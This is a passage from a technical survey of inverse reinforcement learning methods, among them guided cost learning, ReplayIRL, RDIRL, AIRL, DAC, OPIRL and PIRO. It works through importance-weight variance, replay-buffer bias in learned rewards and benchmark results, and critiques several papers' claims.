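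The learner starts from a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. It runs the controller a few times, stores the trajectories and updates the cost using all the stored data. It then improves the controller for the new cost, using a local linear model of the dynamics, and repeats. A limit on how far the controller can move in one iteration keeps it from adapting too much to a poor early cost. The learner estimates Z from the same trajectories it collects to improve the controller, so the cost updates need no extra time on the robot.

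Since the stored trajectories come from several controllers, the learner divides by the average of their densities instead of a single q. It also adds the demonstrations to the sampled set. Finn and colleagues found that without this step the objective often became unbounded on small batches. This happens for the same reason as on the grid. If a region appears only in the demonstrations, the learner can keep lowering that region's cost without increasing its estimate of Z.

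Adding the demonstrations to the samples requires their density, which is unknown, so the learner fits a Gaussian to them. In a test on a simulated point mass with a known true distribution, this approximation raised the divergence between the learned and true trajectories from 230.66 to 272.71, summed over 100 steps. Even the lower figure averages 2.3 per step, about the divergence of a one-dimensional Gaussian with the right spread but a mean two standard deviations off, though Finn and colleagues describe that result as very close to the true distribution. Dropping the importance weights gave a similar mean but greatly overestimated the variance.

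In the 2016 robot experiments, a PR2 learned to perform two tasks by controlling the torques in its seven-jointed arm. It learned from 20 to 30 demonstrations in which a person moved the arm by hand. One task was placing a plate in a dish rack, where an earlier attempt with a hand-written cost function had cracked a plate. The other was pouring almonds into a cup that the robot had to find by camera. The last column gives the results when the robot kept the learned cost function and used it to train a new policy for new positions.

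| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The pouring figures are based on the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup. Guided cost learning used 90 trajectories for the dish, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions. The robot failed at pouring with a simpler cost function that used the input directly instead of learned features.

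The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters most for judging what the learner recovered. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex skills the learned cost tends to account for the demonstrations only locally. Trajectories near the current policy constrain the cost only in that region, so a new policy that starts elsewhere may follow a cost that no data has corrected. For hard tasks, they advise keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is sensible for a robot that has to pour almonds, but it gives up IRL's aim of recovering the reward.

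Guided cost learning also adds two penalties, one favouring smooth costs and the other favouring costs that fall steadily along each demonstration. Both improved results in most simulated settings. Demonstrations alone do not determine a reward's shaping, so the second penalty in effect selects a cost that measures progress towards the end of the demonstration.

### When one trajectory takes all the weight

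Suppose the learner has four trajectories with normalised weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The usual measure of how many samples are really contributing is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ w̄ⱼ²

which is 1/0.9412, or about 1.06. The policy term is then almost entirely the reward gradient of the first trajectory. The update lowers that trajectory's reward relative to the demonstrations whether or not it is typical of what the current policy would do. Once its reward has dropped far enough, another trajectory dominates and the next updates push against that one.

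A modest difference in reward can produce weights like these. If the sampling policy was equally likely to produce all four trajectories, the first needs a total reward only 4.6 higher than each of the others, which over 100 steps is an average of 0.046 per step.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 report by Kong and warn against relying on it. The ESS it gives always lies between 1 and the number of samples, even when the true variance is infinite, and depends only on the weights, not on where the samples are. In the two-room world, four ten-step trajectories that never leave room A have equal weights and an ESS of 4. But if the current reward implies moving to B or staying there with probability 0.9 at each step, the chance of a trajectory never leaving A is one in ten billion. A high ESS is therefore only weak evidence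 that the gradient is reliable, though a low one is a good reason to distrust it.

Long trajectories make the problem worse because the weight is a product with one factor per step. In the same two-room example, an earlier policy that chose B with a lower probability might have produced 1,000 trajectories. Each choice of B multiplies a trajectory's weight by 0.9 divided by the old probability of choosing B, and each choice of A multiplies it by 0.1 divided by the old probability of choosing A. The table gives 1,000 divided by the average squared weight, which approximates the ESS when there are many samples.

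| Old probability of choosing B | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 823 | 678 | 143 |
| 0.80 | 545 | 297 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 7.1 | below 1 | below 1 |

A policy that differs by only ten percentage points is fine at 10 steps but nearly useless at 100, the length of the PR2's trajectories. Replay buffers soon have this problem because they hold mostly old trajectories.

Normalising the weights doesn't help much. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an example where the variance grows exponentially with trajectory length with or without normalisation. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the normalised version can need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories for H steps. High dimension causes a similar problem. In a test in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2021),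 almost all the weight fell on the two samples with the largest weights once there were 100 or more dimensions, however many samples the test used. A 100-step trajectory of a seven-jointed arm is well above that threshold, since it contains 700 torques.

One response is to shorten the product. Per-decision weights use only the factors up to the reward being weighted, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this doesn't always reduce the variance when trajectories have a finite length. Xu, Gao and Hsu instead match the expert's behaviour over short local stretches and join the results in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

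### What clipping and mixtures cost

Clipping caps the largest weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a form of clipping that guarantees a finite variance but biases the largest weights downwards. In IRL, this also biases the learned reward. For the ten-step trajectories from the 50–50 policy, capping each weight at ten times the average raises the ESS from 7 to about 70. But the learner then estimates that the policy its reward implies spends 81% of its steps in B, when the correct figure is 90%.

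The expert also chooses B 90% of the time, so the learner concludes that B needs a higher reward. If it keeps using these trajectories, the gradient reaches zero only when the reward implies choosing B about 98.5% of the time. The odds of choosing B are then 66 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and more data from the old policy would not correct this. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) recommends a higher cap when samples are plentiful, because variance then matters less than bias.

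A mixture density, like the one in guided cost learning, gives less extreme weights. Suppose the store holds k batches of equal size and one of them comes from the policy that the current reward implies. If we divide by the average density of all k policies, no weight can exceed k times the average weight, so the ESS is roughly the size of that one batch or more. Old trajectories can then add information without dominating the estimate.

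If the densities are exact, the only bias comes from normalising the weights, and Elvira and colleagues note that this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N samples. But the learner has to keep every old policy and evaluate every trajectory under all of them. Replacing a density with a guess saves this work but adds a bias that more samples don't remove.

### Pedestrians in a replay buffer

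*Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) presents ReplayIRL, a method that learns how to walk through a crowd from recordings of pedestrians. ReplayIRL trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that already keeps a replay buffer, and reuses trajectories from that buffer to update the reward.

The correct density for a buffer is that of the mixture of all the policies that filled it, but ReplayIRL uses the current policy's density π(a|s). It also mixes in the pedestrians' recorded trajectories. These contain positions but no actions, so π(a|s) cannot be evaluated on them, and ReplayIRL uses a constant, the peak density of a Gaussian policy with a chosen spread.

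The objective has a different form from the one in guided cost learning. In the gradient, each step of a trajectory has its own weight,

e^(γᵗR) / (e^(γᵗR) + π(a|s))

which always lies between 0 and 1. There is no product over steps, so the weights can't collapse as trajectories get longer. But the substituted density pushes the weights of old samples the wrong way. Suppose the discounted reward at some step is zero, the old policy chose the action with density 1, and the current policy would choose it with density 0.01. The weight under the old density would be 0.5. ReplayIRL gives it 0.99, so actions that the policy has abandoned count for more, not less.

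The printed objective also has no maximum if the trajectories have equal lengths. Because every weight is below 1, adding a positive constant to the reward of every state always increases the objective. Doubling the second half of the objective would fix this. The learner penalises large network weights, which may have limited how far the rewards drifted upward in practice.

Despite all this, ReplayIRL worked well in simulation. Baghi and Dudek trained it on one recording from a university campus and tested it on another and on a quieter pavement, replacing one pedestrian at a time with the learned policy. They compared it with det-MEDIRL, their earlier method, which runs the policy afresh for every reward update. ReplayIRL matched the pedestrians' average features after about 100,000 interactions with the simulator, while det-MEDIRL was only starting to converge at 10 million. Training took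 7.2 hours, compared with 28.4 for det-MEDIRL. ReplayIRL also reached its goal without a collision more often.

The hundredfold saving is partly due to how it was measured, because ReplayIRL's features came from its buffer and not from fresh runs of its current policy. The better collision record on the test recordings is firmer evidence that the rough density did little harm here.

With both methods, the simulated agent came close to other pedestrians less often than the real people did. Baghi and Dudek suggest that this is because people walk in groups and the agent is always alone. If so, the learned reward omits the pedestrians' preference for staying near their companions, and a better density would not add it.

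### A second-order update for every expert step

All these methods process demonstrations in batches. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by Ghanem and colleagues that appeared in a journal in 2026, turns guided cost learning into an online method, RDIRL. The obstacle is that the estimate of log Z is the log of an average over trajectories, so it doesn't split into one term per observation that the learner could process and then discard.

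RDIRL replaces it with an upper bound. If N weights yᵢ all lie between a and b, then

log(average of yᵢ) ≤ average of log yᵢ + log[(a + b)² / 4ab]

The log of each weight is −c(τᵢ) − log q(τᵢ), and q doesn't depend on the parameters of the cost. If the last term of the bound is a constant, the loss reduces to

Σᵢ [c(expert sample i) − c(learner's sample i)]

This is a plain sum that no longer contains importance weights. For the four trajectories from earlier, with weights in the ratio 97 : 1 : 1 : 1, the log of the average is 3.2 and the bound is 4.4. In the new loss, all four trajectories count equally.

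The last term isn't constant, because a and b are the smallest and largest weights, which change with the cost. So minimising the new loss does not minimise the bound. The new loss has a simpler justification. If the learner's samples come fresh from the policy that the current cost implies, the correct weights are equal and the difference between the two gradients is the standard one. RDIRL comes close to this condition by replanning with the latest cost at every step. It uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many action sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. With stale samples, dropping the weights would cause the errors that Finn and colleagues found on the point mass.

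For each new expert observation, the learner draws one sample of its own and updates the parameters θ:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ(∇c_expert − ∇c_learner)

Pᵢ = [(Pᵢ₋₁ + Q)⁻¹ + ∇²c_expert − ∇²c_learner]⁻¹

Here ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives. The update is a Newton step, which uses curvature to set the step size separately in each direction. The online methods in earlier sections mostly use only the gradient. The update has the form of an extended Kalman filter, which tracks a hidden state and its uncertainty. In this case the parameters are the state, P is their uncertainty, and Q adds a little uncertainty at each step so that the learner keeps adapting.

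The analogy is weaker than it looks because each measurement in a Kalman filter reduces the uncertainty, so the steps get smaller, whereas RDIRL subtracts one curvature from another and the result can be negative. The networks in the experiments use rectified linear units, so if the output layer is linear, the cost is locally linear in each parameter. The exact second-derivative matrix then has zeros along its diagonal and can add certainty in some directions only by removing it in others. With the experiments' settings, the average step size (a harmonic mean over directions) would grow from 0.01 to at least 0.03 over 200 steps, provided P stays positive definite. The algorithm resets P at the start of every episode.

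P has an entry for every pair of parameters, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. Inverting a general matrix directly takes time that grows with the cube. The networks for the standard control tasks had two layers of 16 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has 577 parameters, so P has about 333,000 entries. The cost network for peg insertion in guided cost learning had about 16,000 parameters, so P would have about 256 million entries.

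RDIRL also compares the expert and the learner only at the current step. Liu and Zhu call this kind of comparison myopic, although MPPI's planning lets the policy itself look ahead.

### What RDIRL's scores measure

The experiments cover five standard control tasks, including CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and HalfCheetah (running). In each task, the learner receives the states, but not the actions, of a single expert trajectory of 150 or 200 steps, and reuses it in every episode. All the competing methods also use MPPI. The table gives the mean true reward as a fraction of the expert's. In the "online" columns, each method updates its reward after every expert observation. AIRL is an adversarial form of IRL, and ML-IRL is a maximum-likelihood form.

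| Method | CartPole, batch | CartPole, online | HalfCheetah, batch | HalfCheetah, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.93 | 0.74 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| AIRL | 0.95 | 0.81 | −0.54 | 0.01 |
| ML-IRL | – | 0.49 | – | 0.14 |
| RDIRL | – | 0.99 | – | 0.49 |

The online columns are the fairer comparison, because the batch methods made only 15 passes of reward updates per episode while RDIRL updated its reward at every step. On CartPole, RDIRL converged within the first episode, and the other methods did worse when they also updated at every step. The HalfCheetah result is less certain. The spread is 0.59 for RDIRL's score and 0.75 for ML-IRL's, and if these are standard deviations over the 12 runs, the scores differ by only about 1.3 standard errors. An earlier version of the paper reported a raw score of 47.16 for RDIRL on this task, which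 would be about 0.94 on the scale implied by the batch methods' scores.

That version also tested the new loss with an ordinary first-order optimiser in batches. This combination scored about the same as guided cost learning, 140.8 against 138.1 on CartPole and −16.1 against −11.3 on HalfCheetah. The gains therefore seem to come from the frequent second-order updates rather than the loss. On Hopper, another running task, the imitation method SQIL scored higher than RDIRL, 257 against 221.

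In the last experiment, a moving target infers a radar's objective from the radar's positions alone. The true objective measures how much information the radar gets about the target. Averaged over all training episodes, RDIRL scored 925, compared with 423 for guided cost learning and less than 200 for GAIL and AIRL. Because of this averaging, a method that learns faster scores higher even if another method ends up equally good.

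None of this shows that RDIRL finds the expert's reward. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the CartPole result as recovering the true reward function, but the evidence is that the learned policy keeps the pole up. The true reward in CartPole is 1 for every step until the pole falls, and a policy trained on a learned cost that favours the states the expert visited would get the same score. The paper's one theorem derives the update equations but doesn't show that the estimates converge, or that the cost they converge to is the expert's.

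## Learning the reward from a replay buffer: off-policy adversarial methods

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) avoids the long product of importance weights by training a classifier on single transitions. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) also tested a classifier-based relative of guided cost learning that uses whole trajectories, but it worked on only the simplest of four control tasks. The original AIRL needs fresh samples from the learner's current policy. Later methods use samples from a replay buffer instead, which greatly reduces the interaction needed with the environment but changes what the learned reward means.

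### A classifier whose score is the reward

The classifier D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. It has a fixed form:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The learner can evaluate its own policy π, so training adjusts only the score f. The learner improves its policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The sum of this reward over a trajectory is the total score plus an entropy bonus, so the learner solves a maximum-entropy problem with f as its reward.

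Given equal numbers of transitions from each side, the best possible classifier has D = ρE/(ρE + ρπ), where ρE and ρπ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, scaled to sum to one. Setting the two expressions for D equal gives

f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log[ρE(s,a)/ρπ(s,a)]

When the learner matches the expert, the ratio is one and f is the log of the expert's policy. Suppose the expert takes its preferred action 90% of the time, and the learner visits the same states but chooses between the two actions at random. The optimal classifier's output D is then 0.64 for the preferred action and 0.17 for the other. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 for both actions, but f is still −0.105 for the preferred action and −2.303 for the other. GAIL's classifier also outputs 0.5 everywhere at that point, but because it doesn't contain π, no reward can be recovered from it.

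The log of the expert's policy is the myopic V = 0 reward from the earlier two-room table, which makes it a poor one to take to a new environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is the reward, and h absorbs the shaping. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the true value function up to a constant, under three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and a chain of "linked" states must connect every pair of states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The two-room world meets these conditions, and g is 2.44 higher in B than in A, which is the correct difference.

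In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward also depended on the action did little better than random behaviour once the dynamics changed. Fu and colleagues also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant", then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a GAIL policy transferred directly. The state-only version did worse at ordinary imitation, scoring 891.9 on HalfCheetah compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted version.

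Even this version of AIRL isn't purely on-policy. Fu and colleagues found that the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward. To reduce this problem, they included samples from the previous 20 iterations in the learner data used to train the classifier. Guided cost learning had the same problem on an almond-pouring task.

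### What a buffer does to the score

If the learner's samples come from a buffer with occupancy ρR, the same algebra gives

f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log[ρE(s,a)/ρR(s,a)]

The current policy no longer cancels. When the learner matches the expert, the second term vanishes only if the buffer matches the expert too.

A small example, not taken from the papers, shows the size of the effect. In a state that the expert and the buffer visit equally often, the expert and the learner both choose between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the buffer holds the two actions in equal numbers. The score is log 0.9 + log(0.9/0.5) = 0.48 for the preferred action and log 0.1 + log(0.1/0.5) = −3.91 for the other. The apparent preference is 4.39, twice the correct 2.20, because the reward still reflects the learner's past behaviour even though the learner now matches the expert.

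Splitting each occupancy into the frequency d of a state and the action probabilities within it separates two errors:

f(s,a) = log πE(a|s) + log[π(a|s)/πR(a|s)] + log[dE(s)/dR(s)]

The middle term compares the current policy with the buffer's average behaviour. The last term gives a bonus to states that the expert visits more often than the learner's past policies did. In general, neither is a shaping term, so either can change which behaviour is optimal.

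In the two-room world, suppose the learner matches the expert but the buffer comes entirely from random behaviour. Fitting AIRL's state-only form to the resulting score makes B worth 6.53 more than A per step instead of 2.44. A new policy trained on that reward would choose B 99.7% of the time, compared with the expert's 90%. Replacing π in the classifier with πR would remove the middle term and reduce the gap from 6.53 to 4.09. This requires the buffer's average action density, which guided cost learning also needs for its mixture.

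The error fades if the buffer discards old data, because a learner that keeps matching the expert eventually fills the buffer with transitions like the expert's. If the buffer keeps everything, early behaviour loses influence only as newer data dilute it. But a buffer covers more of the environment than the latest policy does, which is why Fu and colleagues mixed in old samples. A reward meant for use elsewhere needs this coverage, so fresh samples alone aren't clearly better.

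### Dropping the weights

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) introduced the replay buffer to adversarial imitation in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* to reduce how much interaction GAIL needs. GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert transitions but may need 25 million transitions of its own. Discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy algorithm in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the Q-function. The classifier draws its learner samples from the same buffer as TD3.

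Kostrikov and colleagues give the importance weight that would correct the classifier, ρπ(s,a)/ρR(s,a), but omit it from their algorithm, DAC, because the two densities are hard to estimate and the weights could make the updates very noisy. They report that DAC works well without the weights. With four subsampled demonstrations per task, it needed about a tenth as much interaction as GAIL on average, and it scored higher than GAIL on every MuJoCo task within the first million steps.

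These results don't show that the missing weight is harmless for IRL. DAC keeps the policy and doesn't use the reward after training. The benchmarks measure return, and a learner that exaggerates the expert's preferences may score just as well on that measure, or even better if the expert sometimes acts at random.

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that return can be a misleading measure of a learned reward. GAIL commonly uses the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so the agent gains reward for every step it survives. On the simulated Hopper robot, which has to hop without falling, an agent trained with the classifier fixed at 0.5 everywhere reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, even though it had seen no demonstrations and its reward contained no information about the expert.

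When the task is to finish quickly, the same bias is harmful. In one of their examples, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, while another agent returns to state 1 once before finishing. With γ = 0.99 and the best classifier for these two behaviours, the detour earns about 2.4 and the direct route 1.8. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the learner, so the learner can do best by ending the episode as soon as possible.

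Both problems arise because the algorithms implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after the end of an episode. DAC adds an "absorbing" state after the episode ends and learns its reward as it does for any other state. In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, GAIL's positive reward without the absorbing state failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while DAC learned quickly.

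### Rewards meant for a new environment

DAC uses its classifier only to train a policy. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) replaced this classifier with AIRL's so that the method also produces a reward. Arnob also replaced TD3 with soft actor-critic. Subtracting the policy term log π from the score, as AIRL does, turned out to be a hindrance. Of four ways of computing the policy's reward, using g(s) alone, without log π or the shaping, worked best. Arnob compared the four on only one task with one random seed, so the evidence for this choice is weak.

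The method imitated better than DAC on two MuJoCo tasks within a million steps and about as well on two others after two million. Its rewards transferred less reliably. In a maze where a wall moved from one side to the other, a new policy trained on the learned reward reached the goal, but results varied widely between runs. On the ant with altered legs, retraining failed. Arnob suggests that the leg lengths in this test may favour AIRL.

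Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, try to account for the buffer instead of ignoring it. The learner's aim is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its own occupancy to the expert's, which is the average log ratio of the two under the learner's occupancy. Inserting the buffer's occupancy splits this exactly:

KL(ρπ‖ρE) = E_π[log(ρR/ρE)] + KL(ρπ‖ρR)

A classifier trained on expert and buffer samples estimates the ratio in the first term. Both terms still contain averages over the learner's current behaviour, which a buffer can't supply directly. Hoshino and colleagues replace the second divergence with one that has a convenient dual form, where an auxiliary function x(s,a) takes the place of the unknown density ratio. They then define x as the error in the Bellman equation for some function Q. Along the learner's trajectories, all the Q terms cancel except the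 one at the start, which leaves

(1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + E_R[φ(r(s,a) + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a))]

Here r is log(ρE/ρR), φ is a convex penalty and E_R is an average over the buffer. The critic minimises this expression and the policy maximises it, and neither update needs transitions from the current policy.

The replacement divergence is supposed to be an upper bound on the original KL divergence, so that reducing it also limits the original. The appendix proves this for one choice of penalty, but the experiments use another, for which the bound can fail. For example, if the learner stays in a region that holds a quarter of the buffer, with the same distribution as the buffer has there, then KL(ρπ‖ρR) is 1.39, while the supposed bound is 1.0.

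The split matters more for the reward. In the first equation, the ratio log(ρE/ρR) is the right reward for imitation only because the second term accounts for the learner's distance from the buffer. Together, the two terms can make the policy match the expert even if the buffer doesn't. But someone who uses the learned reward in a new environment keeps only the ratio, which still depends on the buffer, and loses the term that corrected for it.

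OPIRL trains AIRL's classifier on the buffer and then, like Arnob's method, drops log π and the shaping terms and keeps only the remaining reward function. Hoshino and colleagues write this reward as a function of state and action, so AIRL's recovery theorem, which requires a state-only reward, doesn't cover it. Their buffer has room for twice the total number of training steps, so it never discards the earliest behaviour.

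Hoshino and colleagues tested transfer by training new policies on the learned rewards. In the first test, a maze's barrier moved from left to right. In the other two, an ant's legs doubled in length (BigAnt) or its two front legs shrank (AmputatedAnt). The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds. DAC has no reward to transfer, so its row shows how its original policy performed. f-IRL is an on-policy method that matches the expert's state distribution.

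| Method | Maze | BigAnt | AmputatedAnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC (policy only) | −32.1 ± 2.9 | −4.1 ± 25.0 | −39.4 ± 18.9 |
| AIRL | −44.4 ± 12.0 | −42.8 ± 32.3 | −9.1 ± 33.0 |
| f-IRL | −120.0 ± 31.0 | 554.4 ± 317.0 | 463.1 ± 113.6 |
| OPIRL | −14.4 ± 1.2 | 2,024.1 ± 1,434.5 | 621.9 ± 5.0 |
| True reward | −8.4 ± 2.2 | 5,419.4 ± 64.8 | 729.9 ± 9.1 |

On AmputatedAnt, OPIRL's reward led to 85% of the return that the true reward gave, with almost no variation between seeds. On BigAnt it led to 37%, and the standard deviation was 70% of the mean, so at least some of the five rewards must have transferred badly. The BigAnt result is not near-optimal, although Hoshino and colleagues describe it that way.

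AIRL's scores near zero reflect the amount of training more than the quality of its reward. Every method in the imitation tests was limited to one million steps, and Hoshino and colleagues blame this limit for AIRL's poor results. They trained OPIRL's transfer rewards for only 500,000 steps, to keep them from overfitting to the current policy. Fu and colleagues used 10,000 fresh steps for each policy update on the ant. At that rate, a million steps allow 100 updates and 500,000 allow 50. The table is good evidence that OPIRL learns a usable reward from little interaction, but it doesn't show that a buffer yields a better reward than fresh samples when interaction is plentiful.

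It is also unclear why OPIRL succeeded with altered ants when Arnob's method failed, since both use AIRL's classifier and a buffer. OPIRL has the corrected policy objective, stops reward training early and adds a loss that trains the policy to copy an expert action when the critic rates that action above the policy's own. Hoshino and colleagues tested this loss only in imitation, where it sped up early learning. Removing one component at a time in a transfer test would help explain the difference.

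### A reward that moves under the critic

In ordinary off-policy learning the reward function stays fixed while the critic learns, but in adversarial methods every classifier update changes the reward of every transition in the buffer. DAC recomputes the reward with the latest classifier each time it draws a transition, so the rewards it trains on are current. But the critic's estimates still reflect older rewards. If an update lowers all rewards by 0.1, the correct Q-values fall by 10 at γ = 0.99. The critic approaches the new values slowly because it learns partly from its own earlier estimates, and by then the classifier has changed again.

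The buffer adds another delay, which matters even with a perfect critic. Suppose there is a single state with the 90–10 expert, and the learner solves for the best policy after every classifier update, using AIRL's full score. The first policy is random. With fresh samples, the second policy matches the expert, and so do all later ones. With a buffer that keeps an equal batch from every policy, the second policy also chooses the preferred action 90% of the time, but the third chooses it 97% of the time and the seventh 99.5%. By then the preferred action makes up more than 90% of the buffer, so the classifier starts to favour the other action. The fifteenth policy chooses the preferred action only 89% of the time. Smaller policy steps would reduce these swings, but the classifier would still be correcting the average of all past policies instead of the current one.

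All three off-policy methods train the classifier with a gradient penalty, which discourages its output from changing too steeply with its input. The usual version applies the penalty at points between expert and learner samples. Without the penalty, a flexible network trained on only a few demonstrations can learn to recognise the exact expert samples, giving them very high scores and everything nearby very low ones. The policy then gets almost no information from the reward about which direction to move in. Kostrikov and colleagues note that this overfitting is especially easy in off-policy training.

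Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, go further and argue that off-policy adversarial imitation performs well only if the reward is locally Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that around any point it changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. They also study how this condition affects the smoothness of the value function. Their guarantees apply to any reward that meets the condition, whether or not a classifier produced it.

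A simple calculation shows why smoothness in the reward helps the critic, and where it stops helping. Take a deterministic environment and two starting states a distance δ apart. If following the policy stretches the distance between them by at most a factor C per step, their rewards after k steps differ by at most LCᵏδ. Adding these up with discounting, their values differ by at most

Lδ / (1 − γC)

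provided that γC is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the values can change 100 times as fast as the reward. With C = 1.02, γC exceeds 1 and the bound disappears. A walking robot can easily exceed this when a foot lands or slips, so a smooth reward makes the critic's task easier without ensuring that the value function is smooth.

For reward recovery, the penalty is also an assumption about the expert. It prevents the score from reaching log(ρE/ρR) where that ratio changes sharply, so the recovered reward is smoother than the data suggest. This smoothing might happen to reduce the buffer's error, but it will also blur a true reward that jumps, such as one for touching a target.

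Putting the expert's transitions in the buffer can also steady training. The effect depends on which part of the algorithm uses them. They give the critic examples of good behaviour that the learner might take a long time to find. HyPE, one of the methods compared in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025), trains its policy on a mixture of expert and learner transitions to cut unnecessary exploration. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a related aim and uses offline reinforcement learning algorithms to keep the policy close to the expert's data.

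Adding expert transitions to the classifier's learner samples instead puts an upper limit on log(ρE/ρR). If they make up half of those samples, ρE can never be more than twice the mixture density ρR, so the log-ratio can't exceed log 2. Guided cost learning mixed in demonstrations for a similar reason. However, the ratio can still be arbitrarily low for actions the expert avoids. In the 90–10 example, a half-expert mixture reduces the apparent preference from 4.39 to 3.55, still well above 2.20.

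### Limiting how far the reward can move

Chen and colleagues restrict the reward update itself. Their framework, trust region reward optimisation, is separate from Diwan and colleagues' trust region method. The learner starts from a reward r_old and the policy π_old that is optimal for it. For a candidate reward, it computes a surrogate objective, the expert's return minus the return of π_old. At r_old, this surrogate has the same value and slope as the log-likelihood of the expert's behaviour, up to a constant. It becomes inaccurate further from r_old because it doesn't account for how the policy would respond to the new reward.

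Their main theorem limits the inaccuracy. If ε is the largest change in the reward of any state and action, then

log-likelihood ≥ surrogate − Cε

The constant C depends on the number of actions, the largest reward and the discount factor, and it grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴. If the learner always picks the reward that maximises the right-hand side, the likelihood never falls. This assumes finitely many actions and an exactly optimal policy after every update. Chen and colleagues describe the result as the first formal stability guarantee for IRL.

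But the guarantee holds because the reward never changes. Changing every reward by at most ε can raise the expert's return by at most ε/(1 − γ) and lower that of π_old by at most the same amount, so the surrogate can gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is always less than the penalty Cε. For the CartPole task, with γ = 0.9, Chen and colleagues calculate that C is about 111,374, while the surrogate can gain at most 20ε. Maximising the surrogate minus the penalty therefore leaves the reward unchanged. They note in a footnote that the surrogate might peak at the old reward but set this problem aside. With their constant, it happens at every update. A penalty proportional to ε² could avoid this, since the surrogate's error is also second order for small changes.

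The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable coefficient. It also replaces the maximum change in reward with the square root of the sum of squared changes over sampled transitions. The coefficient rises when the reward changes by more than a target amount and falls when it changes by much less. On CartPole, this version reached a final return of 313.6, compared with 19.1 with the theoretical constant.

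The table compares PIRO with the best other method on each task, with results averaged over five runs. The learner had ten expert trajectories for the pen task, in which a simulated hand has to turn a pen, and one for every other task.

| Task | Expert | Best other method | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926.2 | 5,382.5 | 5,967.2 |
| Humanoid | 5,501.0 | 5,573.4 | 5,954.9 |
| Walker | 5,524.5 | 4,794.7 | 5,643.7 |
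| Hopper | 3,632.8 | 3,535.7 | 3,362.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266.1 | 11,873.2 | 12,587.4 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 35.6 | 11.9 | 25.7 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| Turning a pen | 1,062.5 | 44.1 | 254.0 |

PIRO did best on eight of the nine tasks. Its largest relative gains were on the maze and pen tasks, where it still fell well short of the expert. It was among the slowest methods per iteration. On a 7 × 7 grid, its state-only reward closely matched the true one. Chen and colleagues also retrained a simulated lunar lander on a learned reward after adding wind, and the new policy usually landed safely.

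These scores are hard to credit to the limit on reward changes. For every task in the table, the listed settings take one gradient step on the reward per iteration. The new and old rewards are identical at the start of that step, so the penalty is at its minimum and does not affect the step's direction. If the code follows these settings, PIRO takes an ordinary likelihood gradient step each time. This would also explain why changing the target and the adjustment factors made little difference in the sensitivity tests.

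PIRO updates its reward with fresh rollouts from the current policy, and only its soft actor-critic reuses old data. This avoids the error that replay-buffer data would introduce into the reward, but it requires new interaction, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation for tasks where samples are hard to collect.

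## A physical robot that learns its reward while it practises

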